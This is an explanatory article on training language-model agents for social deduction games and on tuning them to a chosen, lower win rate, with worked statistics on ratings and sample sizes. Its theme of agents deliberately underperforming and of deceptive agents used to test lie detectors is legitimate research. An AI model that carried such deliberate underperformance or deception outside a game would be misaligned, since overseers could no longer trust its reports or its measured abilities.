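# Controlling the skill level of language-model agents in social deduction games

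## Hidden-role games and the language models that play them

In a social deduction game, players have secret roles and must work out who is on which side by talking and voting. The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia, in which a few players who know one another's roles lie to survive among a larger group who know only their own. Dmitry Davidoff created the game in 1986 while he was a psychology student in Moscow, and Andrew Plotkin later replaced the mafiosi with werewolves.

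Researchers now have language models play hidden-role games, partly because players must persuade, deceive and detect deception, and partly because every game ends with a clear winner. Most of this work tries to build players that win as often as possible, though a smaller line of work aims for a win rate chosen in advance.

### One night and one day of Werewolf

The nine-player version has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, and three members of the village with special powers: a seer, a witch and a hunter. The invented game below follows the rules that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took from the online platform Fanlang in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*. Players 2, 5 and 8 are the werewolves, player 4 is the seer, player 7 is the witch, player 9 is the hunter, and players 1, 3 and 6 are ordinary villagers. The werewolves know who their partners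 are, but everyone else knows only their own role.

At night the werewolves choose player 6 as their victim by majority vote. The witch has an antidote that can save the night's victim and a poison that can kill anyone. She can use each once, and she keeps both for later. The seer, who can learn which side one player is on each night, checks player 5 and finds a werewolf.

In the morning a moderator announces that player 6 has died, but not how. Player 6's last words contain nothing useful, and the others then speak in turn without interruption. Player 8 speaks early, claims to be the seer and accuses player 3. Player 4, the real seer, speaks near the end and truthfully says that player 5 is a werewolf and player 8 is lying. Two players now claim to be the seer, and the village has no proof of which one is. Players 1 and 9 believe the earlier claim and join the three werewolves in voting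 against player 3, for a total of five votes. Only players 3, 4 and 7 vote for player 5. Player 3 leaves the game, and the moderator does not reveal their role.

The village wins once all three werewolves are out. The werewolves win once either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles are out. After a single day, player 1 is the only ordinary villager left, so the werewolves need only get rid of player 1 to win. The village still has a witch with both potions, a seer who knows who two of the werewolves are, and a hunter who may shoot one player if voted out or killed by werewolves.

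Researchers vary these rules. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, mostly replace the hunter with a guard, who can protect one player each night. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) uses seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers.

### Avalon, One Night Werewolf and Among Us

*LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) uses a six-player version of Avalon with four good players and two evil ones. Players vote on who goes on each quest, and the quest fails if any team member secretly chooses "fail". The evil side wins after three failed quests, and the good side wins after three successful ones. However, *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) explains that evil still wins after three successes if its Assassin can identify Merlin, the good player who knew all along which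 players were evil.

One Night Werewolf has one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles can swap players' cards during the night. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the seer sees a werewolf and the robber then takes that player's card, so the seer's information is false by morning.

In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while impostors kill them one by one, and anyone who finds a body can call a meeting to discuss and vote. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) built a text version for language models in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. In this version, the crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win when there are as many of them as crewmates.

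### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and produces text. To play a hidden-role game, it needs a program that gives it a role, records past votes and submits the model's new votes. The model and the program together make up an agent.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe such a program for eight-player Werewolf. At each decision the model receives a prompt with four parts:

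- the rules, the player's secret role, and an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival;
- the current state of the game, including anything that this role alone may know;
- a log of every event the player has witnessed, along with the model's own earlier reasoning;
- the task of the moment, such as writing a message to the group or choosing a player to investigate.

The program tags every event with a list of who may see it. In the invented game, player 8's prompt would name players 2 and 5 as partners, but player 4's would not. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) achieves the same effect with a moderator that sends night messages only to the players concerned and lists their options. Ye and colleagues also separate the information in the prompt by reliability. They present votes and deaths as facts and put speeches under a separate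 heading, with a warning that they may contain lies.

The model returns private reasoning, which no other player sees, and then a speech, a vote or a night action, depending on the phase. In Game Arena, if the program cannot parse the reply, it prompts the model again, and after a set number of failures the player forfeits the turn.

Players in these games make two kinds of moves, speech and actions. A vote or a night action is a choice from a short list. The program can check that the choice is legal, and the choice changes the game directly. A speech is open-ended and affects the game only by changing what other players believe and do. A player's speech and actions can also conflict. For example, a werewolf may defend a partner all day and then vote against that partner to look innocent. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) further divides speech into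 content and wording. In the Werewolf framework it uses, an utterance begins as a formal record (player 4 believes player 5 to be a werewolf) and is then turned into a sentence, so an experimenter can reword the sentence without changing the claim.

Some designers therefore give the two jobs to different components. Wu and colleagues use a language model to extract the main claims from other players' speeches, a separate network called the Thinker to decide what to do and what to say, and a language model again to turn the decision into a speech. *DVM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for the Dynamic Victory Manager, the agent trained to aim for a chosen win rate. Its Predictor guesses who is on which side, its Decider chooses actions, and its Discussor writes the speeches. Ye and colleagues object that reducing a speech to a table of facts loses information, and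 that talking and deciding are too closely connected to separate in a game like Werewolf, so they train one model to do both. Separate components are useful for building an adjustable player, though, because they make it possible to weaken an agent's decisions and leave its speech as fluent as before.

### Policies, rewards and training

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every option. For example, a seer's policy on the first night might give a 20 per cent probability to checking player 5 and divide the rest among the seven other players the seer could check. When a language model makes the decisions itself, its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next words, and training can change those too.

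Training often starts with imitation, in which the network learns to predict what human players did in recorded games. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy. The agent plays, the training program assigns numerical rewards, and the actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on who won the game, like the +1 that crewmates receive for a win at Among Us in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A step reward follows a single decision, such as the witch poisoning a werewolf.

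This takes more games than human opponents could play. In self-play, copies of the agent fill the other seats, so the opponents improve as the agent does. But the agent may learn to beat only its current self. Wu and colleagues guard against this by mixing in older versions. On average, three of the nine players use the newest policy, and the program draws policies for the other six from the last 500 saved.

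Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is used to train DVM's Decider, is a common method for updating a policy from rewards. After a batch of games, it estimates whether each decision led to a better or worse result than expected from that position, then makes the better choices more likely and the worse ones less likely. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because games played with the old policy are a poor guide to one that behaves very differently.

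Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model without a separate reward score. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. This suits questions with a known answer. For DVM's Predictor, the good reply is the players' true roles and the bad reply is the Predictor's own guess. Ye and colleagues point out that pairs are harder to get for speeches and votes, because a player faces each situation once and gives one reply. They instead use a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which only needs each reply to be labeled acceptable or unacceptable.

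### Why anyone would want less than the best play

Contests between models are meant to elicit their strongest play. Game Arena's chess prompt tells the model to "play your strongest move" because, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note, a model might otherwise reasonably interpret the task as a friendly game. How well a model plays therefore depends on its goal as well as its ability.

There are good reasons to want a weaker agent. The most common comes from game development, where computer-controlled players should suit the people they play with. A beginner who faces three expert liars loses without learning why. The problem is worse in a group game than in chess, because one overpowering werewolf spoils the game for everyone. Zhang and colleagues give adjustable difficulty as a main motive for DVM, and video games have long adjusted difficulty during play.

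Someone learning to play the seer may want to practice against werewolves whose stories contain a flaw that a careful listener could catch. The learner may also want the werewolves to stay at that level for twenty games in a row, so that any improvement in the results comes from the learner. The same goes for a model in training.

Zhang and colleagues also mention safety and fairness, though only briefly. The safety argument is clearest for lie detectors. If a researcher tests one on a single deceptive agent, the result applies to liars of about that ability and may not hold for better ones. Testing it on agents of several known strengths would let the researcher see where detection starts to fail.

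### What "skill level" can mean

These uses do not all call for the same kind of weakness, because "skill level" has at least three meanings.

Skill can mean win rate, the share of games won by the agent's side under stated rules and against stated opponents. DVM's training targets this measure. Win rate is easy to count, but it describes results over many games, not play in any single game, and in Werewolf it depends on the whole team's play.

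Skill level can also mean the quality of each decision, judged by what the player knew at the time. In the invented game, the seer checked a werewolf, reported it honestly and voted correctly, but the village still voted out one of its own. Ye and colleagues point out that a team's victory does not show that each member played well. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds that very different behaviour can lead to the same result. Two agents might each win three games in ten, one by making mediocre choices in every game and the other by playing very well in some games and voting out its own seer in the rest.

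Finally, it can mean resemblance to a human player of a given level. Human beginners make recognisable mistakes, such as believing the first person who claims to be the seer or forgetting who voted for whom. An agent that loses every third game on purpose could match a beginner's win rate without making any of those mistakes. Researchers measure resemblance separately from winning. Ye and colleagues asked human players to judge whether each of the other participants in a game was a person or a machine, and the 2026 study had evaluators score human-like play and strategic correctness on separate scales.

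An opponent for beginners should probably resemble human players above all, since beginners need to practise against the mistakes that people make. A researcher testing a lie detector needs to know how good the agent's individual lies are. Setting a target win rate does not by itself determine how humanlike an agent is or how well it lies.

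## What a win rate measures when roles and teams are unequal

A win rate can change a lot when the rules change, even if the agent stays the same, so a target win rate alone does not specify an agent's skill level. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games of Werewolf under each of four sets of rules. The village won 73.4% of the games under the first set and 56.7% under the last.

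### One model under four sets of rules

Game Arena's version has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Nights and days run much as in the invented game above, except that the doctor protects someone each night, the second werewolf sees the first one's vote before voting, and the survivors speak for up to two rounds before they vote. The moderator also reveals the role of everyone who leaves the game. The werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players, so if they kill someone every night, the village loses after two wrong votes.

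Under the standard rules, the village had a plan that the werewolves could hardly counter. The seer announced their role immediately, and the doctor protected them every night. The seer could then report another player's role each morning, and the werewolves could stop this only by happening to target the doctor. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted a game that depends more on persuasion, so they changed the four rules listed in the first four rows of this table.

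| | Standard | No self-protection | Fixed order | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks and votes first | Random | Random | Always the same | Rotates |
| A tied vote | Removes a player at random | Removes a player at random | Removes nobody | Removes nobody |
| Doctor may protect themselves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player two nights running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
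| Village win rate | 73.4% ± 3.9 | 72.4% ± 3.9 | 60.6% ± 4.3 | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

The four changes together clearly matter, since the total fall of 16.7 points is far larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. Their separate effects are less clear. Banning self-protection changed almost nothing. The biggest fall, 11.8 points, came when tied votes stopped removing anyone, but the speaking order became fixed in the same step. The tie rule is a plausible cause because a tie between a werewolf and a villager used to remove the werewolf about half the time, and now it wastes the village's only vote of the day. The ban on protecting the same player twice in a row is aimed most directly at the seer-and-doctor plan, but it came only in the last step, where the fall of 3.9 points is small enough to be chance.

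The baseline also depends on which model is playing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that theirs would shift with a different model. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier benchmark from Google, has the same eight roles, but the village and the werewolves split the wins fairly evenly when a single model played both sides.

Changing one seat can matter more than all four of Game Arena's changes. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only by being voted out. With GPT-4.1 in every seat, the village won 35% of games. When an ordinary villager replaced the Jester, the village won all 11 games. The werewolves won only 8% of games with the Jester and none without it, so the village's gain came from the Jester's absence.

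Rules also affect the overall win rate of a player who takes a random seat each game. In eight-player Werewolf, such a player is a werewolf a quarter of the time. If everyone is equally good, the player wins about 53% of games under Game Arena's balanced rules and about 62% under the standard ones, a nine-point difference due entirely to the rules.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Researchers often turn results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

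chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%.

In chess it is clear whose ratings should change after a game, but in Werewolf eight players share the result. The usual workaround is to count a win for one model over another whenever the first is on the winning side and the second is on the losing side. This narrows the gaps between ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is 800 points above GPT-5 mini in Game Arena's chess ratings, so it should win about 99% of their games. In Werewolf the gap is 151 points, which implies a win rate of about 70%. The gap is probably smaller partly because six other players also influence each game.

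Teams made of one model produce much wider gaps. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which each role has its own power. In each game, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra came out about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, equivalent to winning 92% of their games. That figure compares whole teams, and a single Astra among seven strangers would have much less control over the result.

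A single rating describes average performance, so it depends on what the average includes. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) took 500 test prompts for rating chatbots and added extra copies of those on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies added, Gemini dropped well down the Elo ranking, although neither it nor its rivals had changed. Werewolf ratings are skewed in the same way because some roles are repeated. Half of Game Arena's seats belong to ordinary villagers and only one to the seer, so an average over random seats counts play as a villager four times as heavily as play as the seer. A model could therefore play the seer very badly and still have a respectable rating.

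Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no exceptions among their eight models across all 31,472 games. But when they sampled 1,000 games at a time from the same data, they found about two rock-paper-scissors loops per sample. A loop in a small benchmark may therefore be due to chance.

### Separating the model from the role

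To avoid the averaging problem, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted game-theoretic evaluation, a method that Liu and colleagues had designed for chatbots. For each model in each role, they first calculate the share of games that the model's side won. Werewolves and villagers have different chances of winning, but this difference cancels out because the method then compares only models in the same role.

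The comparison uses a second game with three imaginary players. Players A and B each choose a model, and the third player chooses a role. A's payoff is the win rate of A's model in that role minus the win rate of B's model. B's payoff is the negative of A's, and the third player's payoff is the absolute difference between the two win rates.

Suppose model X wins 62% of its games as the seer and model Y wins 52%. As the doctor, X wins 57% and Y wins 56%. The third player earns the gap between the two win rates, which is ten points for choosing the seer and one for choosing the doctor. Roles in which models' win rates differ widely therefore get more weight than roles that all models play about equally well, however many seats each role has.

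A large gap between win rates can also be due to luck. Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues convert the win rates into the probability that one model's true win rate in a role is higher than the other's. When the results are noisy, this probability moves towards one half, and the third player has less reason to choose that role.

Solving the game means finding a correlated equilibrium, which gives a probability to every combination of a role and two models such that no player would gain by departing from the choice assigned to them. A game can have many of these equilibria, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the one that spreads its probabilities most widely, so that as many roles and models as possible count. They rejected the better-known Nash equilibrium because it might concentrate on a single role, making the ratings depend on the noise in that role's results.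 Their code is in the open-source library *polarix*.

Liu and colleagues define a model's rating as how much a player would gain on average by always choosing that model instead of following this equilibrium, against the opponents and roles the equilibrium produces. Nobody can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, so the best models score about zero and the others below zero.

Because the rating is an average over roles, it can also be split by role. Each role contributes the probability of that role multiplied by how much better or worse the model does in it than the equilibrium payoff. If the seer comes up 40% of the time and the model does 5 points worse there, the seer role takes 2 points off the model's rating. (These numbers are invented.)

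The method still gives each player credit for the whole team's result. It relies on thousands of games with changing line-ups to even out good and bad teammates. The resulting measure describes a model's play only among the other models in the pool.

### What 31,472 games showed

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose their models in February 2026. This table lists the game-theoretic and Elo ratings of the eight models that played Werewolf, with the weakest model's Elo rating set to zero.

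| Model | Game-theoretic rating (95% interval) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 |
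| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

Both methods put the models in the same order, so the more complex one didn't change the overall ranking here. It is useful because it separates results by role. The two Gemini models did well as werewolves and in all three village roles, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning fell behind particularly as the seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that they struggled to share what they knew without looking suspicious. Sonnet's overall Elo of 96 would not help someone choose a weak seer for a beginner to play against.

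Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also used the games to measure how individual teammates affect a side's win rate, by comparing teams that differed only in which model played a given role. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved its side's win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and GPT-5 mini were generally weak teammates. Sonnet 4.5's effect depended on its role and on the rest of the team.

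Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues were less successful at finding out which pairs of models work well together. Many of the 28 possible pairs ended up within a few Elo points of each other. They suspect missing data, because 368 of the 756 comparisons between pairs are empty, but 336 of those are empty because two pairs that share a model can never face each other under their definition. It seems more likely that the pairs really are close in strength, or that one pair has too little influence on an eight-player game for the difference to show.

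Another way to separate the roles is to score what each player did, regardless of who won. *WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each role its own measure. For example, a seer's score is the share of werewolves they investigated, and a witch's is the share of potions that saved a villager or poisoned a werewolf. These measures reflect the quality of individual decisions more closely than a win rate does, but they are not obviously better guides to skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several general measures of this kind and found that they barely separated the models. All eight models identified other players' roles with a precision of about 0.65, and nearly all their votes counted as successful, largely because players tend to agree on a target before voting. A good player can also get a low survival score, since a seer sometimes helps the village most by dying.

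Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the table. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the Werewolf leaderboard dated 22 January 2026 in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. By 2 April, GPT-5.4 had taken first place with a rating of 0.08%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). The new leader's rating is no higher than the old leader's because the best model in the pool always scores about zero. The ratings can therefore show which model leads at a given time, but not how much stronger the leaders have become. Patel's results from November 2026 suggest a large improvement, though in a different game.

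### Separate ratings for each side

Some benchmarks use a simpler method and give each model one rating per side. Foaster, a French startup, does this for a six-player game of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks ties. Each game sets one model against another, and across games the two play each side equally often.

GPT-5 led with an overall rating of 1,492 and 96.7% of its games won, as The Decoder reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second at 1,261, and Kimi K2 was well behind at 1,130. As werewolves, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 were level, with ratings of 1,163 and 1,168 on Foaster's page. Gemini owed its overall lead to its play as a villager. A researcher who used the overall ratings to pick a strong liar and a weaker one would have ended up with two liars of about the same strength. (Foaster has added models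 since The Decoder's report, so the two sets of ratings may not come from exactly the same games.)

A win rate for one side means little until it is compared with other players' win rates on that side. Clocktower Radio lists each model's win rates as good and as evil in Blood on the Clocktower. MiMo-V2.5-Pro wins 83% of its games as good and 50% as evil, and Kimi K2.6 wins 69% and 62%. All of the top eight models win more often as good, so part of the difference probably comes from the game. Only one other model in the top eight has a higher win rate as evil than Kimi, even though Kimi wins less often as evil than as good.

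Splitting the results by team also leaves fewer games for each win rate. Foaster's seven models played 210 games, ten per pair, so each model played about 30 games as the werewolves and 30 as the village.

### How many games it takes

If an agent wins a share p of n games, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This assumes that the games are independent, which may fail if opponents remember earlier games and adapt. The margins, in percentage points, are:

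| Games | Win rate near 50% | Near 20% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 18 | ± 14 |
| 100 | ± 10 | ± 8 |
| 400 | ± 5 | ± 4 |
| 1,000 | ± 3 | ± 2.5 |

Thirty games, the number in each test of DVM's agents, are therefore too few to reliably distinguish an agent that wins half its games from one that wins two thirds. Xia and colleagues used only ten games per configuration. Ratings are just as uncertain after a few dozen games. In an earlier version of Clocktower Radio's table, Kimi K2.6 was first with a rating of 1,747 ± 105 after 34 matches. MiMo-V2.5-Pro later overtook it, but the two models' rating ranges still overlapped.

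The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when an agent wins or loses every game. Mittal used Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For the village that won 11 games out of 11, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 100%. This is entirely above the interval for games with a Jester (19% to 54%), so the difference holds up despite the small number of games.

Comparing two agents takes more games than measuring one. Suppose one really wins 50% of its games and the other 60%. The usual standard is to play enough games to have an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The number of games for each agent is roughly

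(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to about 385. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 games per agent is a fair figure. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 each. Checking one agent against a fixed target is cheaper, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain: about 195 games are enough to catch an agent that should win 50% but actually wins 60%.

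Large differences take far fewer games to detect. About 15 per agent would separate a 50% win rate from the 92% that Patel's ratings imply for Astra against Opus 4.6. But testing an adjustable agent requires detecting smaller differences, and long games between strong models are expensive. Patel spent about $20,000 on building and running the whole benchmark. Its 386 ranking games, which were spread over many models, would barely be enough for one of the two agents in a comparison between 50% and 60%.

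### Stating a target in full

The instruction "win 40% of games" is incomplete because whether an agent can follow it depends on the game's rules. Suppose an agent as strong as Gemini 3 Pro Preview plays a werewolf, with copies of that model in the other seven seats. Under Game Arena's balanced rules, the werewolves win 43.3% of such games, so the agent only has to play slightly worse than its best to hit the target. Under the standard rules they win 26.6%, so 40% is above the agent's ceiling, the highest win rate it can reach against those opponents.

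A usable target has to state:

- the role, or the mix of roles if the agent changes seats;
- the rules, down to what happens after a tied vote;
- the teammates, including whether they are trying to win or also aiming at a target, since two werewolves who both hold back will lose more often than either intended;
- the opponents, by model and version, and how hard they are trying;
- the number of games, and how large a miss counts as a failure.

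For example, the agent should win 40% of 400 games, give or take 5 percentage points, when it plays as a werewolf under Game Arena's balanced rules. Its werewolf partner is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and six copies of the same model play for the village. All seven play to win.

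## How strong players are trained, and which rewards work

A designer can only lower an agent's win rate from its maximum, so covering a wide range of target win rates requires a strong player. A language model with no training in the game is often a poor starting point, even when it reasons well. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then play it. In all 100 games the model concluded that it should choose at random, but its choices leaned towards rock, so an opponent who always played paper would have won more often than they lost. A plain language-model agent showed a similar bias in Werewolf. The werewolves should choose their first-night victim at random, because the doctor is trying to guess whom to protect, but the agent clearly favoured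 player 0.

Training can remove such habits. Researchers train different parts of the agent, and which part they train determines whether a designer could later reduce the agent's strength in a single place.

### Picking from a language model's suggestions

Xu and colleagues leave the language model as it is and train a small network to choose among its suggestions. At each decision in their seven-player game, the agent goes through three steps:

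1. The language model sorts what it has seen and heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies, and guesses everyone's role.
2. It suggests three different moves, such as three speeches with different strategies or three players to protect.
3. The small network picks one.

The speeches are new every time, so the network cannot choose from a fixed list of options. Instead, it converts the situation and each suggestion into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives a higher probability to suggestions that better match the situation.

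Most of the benefit came from having the network choose among the language model's three suggestions. When the language model chose instead, the win rate against copies of the full agent fell from 30% to 23% on the village side and from 70% to 61% as a werewolf. An agent that made only one suggestion had similar win rates (22% and 61%). In games with six human players, the full agent won 52% of the time, the same as a human in that seat, and the plain language-model agent won 42%. Each figure is based on about 100 games, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

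### Planning the speech as well as the vote

Wu and colleagues' trained network, the Thinker, plans each speech itself rather than picking from finished suggestions. The plan is a table with a row for every player and a column for every attribute, such as the player's supposed role or whether the speaker wants them voted out. The Thinker fills in each cell by choosing from a short list, so the same training works for speeches and votes. After the language model writes the speech, the program converts the text back into a table and compares it with the plan. If they conflict, the model tries again, and after too many failures the program uses a rule-based speech instead.

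Werewolves benefited most from having a plan. Human evaluators checked the speeches for obvious errors, such as a player admitting to being a werewolf. When GPT-4 played a werewolf, 67% of its speeches had no such errors, and the Thinker's plans raised this to 96%. GPT-3.5 only improved from 25% to 29%, because it often revealed its role even when told not to. The highest skill an agent can reach therefore depends on the language model as well as on the network that directs it.

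The Thinker can also train without a language model. During training it reads other players' speech plans directly, as if they were claims extracted from real speeches, which makes games much faster. Wu and colleagues compared it with a version of Xu and colleagues' design. The language model in that design was too slow to make suggestions during live training, so they trained the network on recorded games instead. That version won 47.8% of its games and the Thinker won 53.5%, but the comparison was not entirely fair because that version could not be trained on live games.

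Reinforcement learning also changed how the werewolves played. Wu and colleagues combined it with imitation of human games, and when they reduced the weight on imitation to zero, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the seer. That bluff is a standard human tactic, but it is hard to do well, and pretending to be an ordinary villager was easier to learn. They kept a small weight on imitation to preserve the bluff. A designer building a practice partner for people might want a larger weight.

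### Training the language model itself

*Latent-space policy optimization*, the method in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, starts by having a language model play 1,000 games against itself. A program then sorts each role's speeches by meaning into two or three groups. One group might contain speeches in which a werewolf pretends to be the seer. Players now choose among these groups during discussion, which makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimization, a method best known from poker. This method repeatedly calculates how much better each option would have done than the current strategy, and shifts the strategy towards the options that would have improved it most. Preference training then makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of speech that the resulting strategy favours, and the cycle repeats with one more group per role.

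In the first round, one group consisted of werewolves accidentally revealing their role, but later rounds had no such group. Between the first round and the third, the agent's win rate against the final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the village.

Ye and colleagues label individual moves as acceptable or unacceptable instead of using the simplified game. Some labels come from rules of thumb (a witch should poison werewolves) and some from votes (a speech was probably bad if the other players then voted the speaker out). A second language model checks speeches for false statements. Before this stage, the playing model learns from 331 games in which experienced players wrote down their reasoning.

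The trained model averaged a 61% win rate in a tournament with six other agents, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That average includes an assumed 50% win rate against itself, and without it the average is 63%. The model also won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced human players.

Training opponents affected how strong a model became. A smaller model that Ye and colleagues trained only against copies of itself won 44% of its games against GPT-4o, while one trained with a mixture of models won 63%. Xu and colleagues also got better results from mixed opponents, though the gain was only four points on each side.

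*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also trains the language model directly, in a version of Among Us with one impostor. The same model moves around the map, talks and votes.

### Where a designer could turn the strength down

| Design | What training changes | Where strength could be set |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A small network that picks a suggestion | At the pick, for speeches and actions |
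| Wu and colleagues | The Thinker, which chooses actions and plans speeches | In the Thinker's choices |
| Latent-space policy optimization | The language model | Only in a variant that keeps the small game's solution as a separate step |
| Ye and colleagues | The language model | No separate step |
| Among Us | The language model | At moves and votes, which come from a list of legal options, but not at speeches |

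For example, a designer could weaken Xu and colleagues' agent by using the network's second choice in a fixed share of decisions. A similar change could be made to the Decider in DVM. None of the five designs in the table was built for this purpose, and nobody has tested them at reduced strength.

Using a separate step does not seem to weaken an agent much. The variant of latent-space policy optimization draws a kind of speech from the small game's solution, then shows the unchanged language model some examples to follow. It won 25% of games as the village and 63% as the werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for an agent whose language model had been through one round of training. The reported uncertainties of 8 to 12 points are larger than either gap. In Ye and colleagues' tournament, their own model won 53% of 100 games against an agent modelled on Wu and colleagues' design, which is close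 to even.

The bigger drawback is inflexibility. When Ye and colleagues replaced the guard with a hunter, the separate policy no longer worked, because it had learned to choose only among the old roles' actions. Their own model played the new version without retraining and averaged 56%, level with GPT-4o.

### The credit-assignment problem

All these methods need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, and the result of the game is a poor guide. In the invented game from the first section, players 1 and 9 voted against an innocent villager while the seer voted correctly. If the village recovers and wins, a reward for winning makes all three votes more likely, including the two bad ones. If the village loses, the same reward makes the seer less likely to check a werewolf and report it honestly. Working out which decisions deserve credit for a result is called the credit-assignment problem.

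In principle, an agent can learn from wins and losses alone if it plays enough games, because good decisions turn up slightly more often in wins. But the number of games can be very large. Suppose that one way of voting on the first day wins 52% of games and another wins 50%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two agents, detecting this difference reliably would take about 9,800 games with each choice. A reward for voting against a werewolf gives the agent feedback on each vote as soon as it is cast.

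Ye and colleagues trained one model on moves labelled individually, and another on moves labelled acceptable if they came from a winning game and unacceptable if they came from a losing one. Against the same three opponents, the model with individual labels won 5 to 8 points more often. If each pairing had 100 games, as in the main tournament, each gap alone could be due to chance, but all three favour the same model.

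Most designers therefore add rewards for events during the game, though in very different proportions. Xu and colleagues give 100 points for winning and one for a villager's correct vote. Latent-space policy optimization gives 300 and 20 for the same events. Wu and colleagues give a villager two points for either a win or a correct vote, so a few correct votes outweigh the result. They also reward werewolves for being believed. If the villagers' networks put the probability that a werewolf is the seer at 10% before its speech and 60% after, the werewolf earns two points, half as much as for winning the game.

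The Among Us crewmates learn from a similar measurement. After each message, the program prompts every crewmate to name the player they would vote for if they had to decide immediately. Training rewards listeners for naming the real impostor and speakers for moving the others' answers towards the correct one. Training this way doubled the crew's win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

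### Six games trained on wins alone

The most detailed evidence on rewards comes from a 2026 study of reinforcement fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that built DVM. In their first experiment, they trained a language model to play one seat in each of six games, while other, fixed models filled the remaining seats. The trained model's role varied from game to game. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, so its average reward equals its win rate.

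| Game | Average during training | At the end | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 61% | 63% | Highest of the six |
| One Night Werewolf | 52% | Close to the start | No lasting gain |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 48% | 50% | Peaked near 75% |
| Spyfall | 40% | 50% | Mostly flat |
| Avalon | 25% | 39% | Began near 23% |
| Werewolf | – | 38% | Peaked near 88% |

In Werewolf, the win rate fell from nearly 90% to below 40%. Some of that fall is probably noise, because the highest point of a fluctuating win rate is partly luck. Either way, the training did not produce a player that won reliably. Results were best in Secret Hitler, perhaps because its elections and policies give players clearer evidence about who is on which side.

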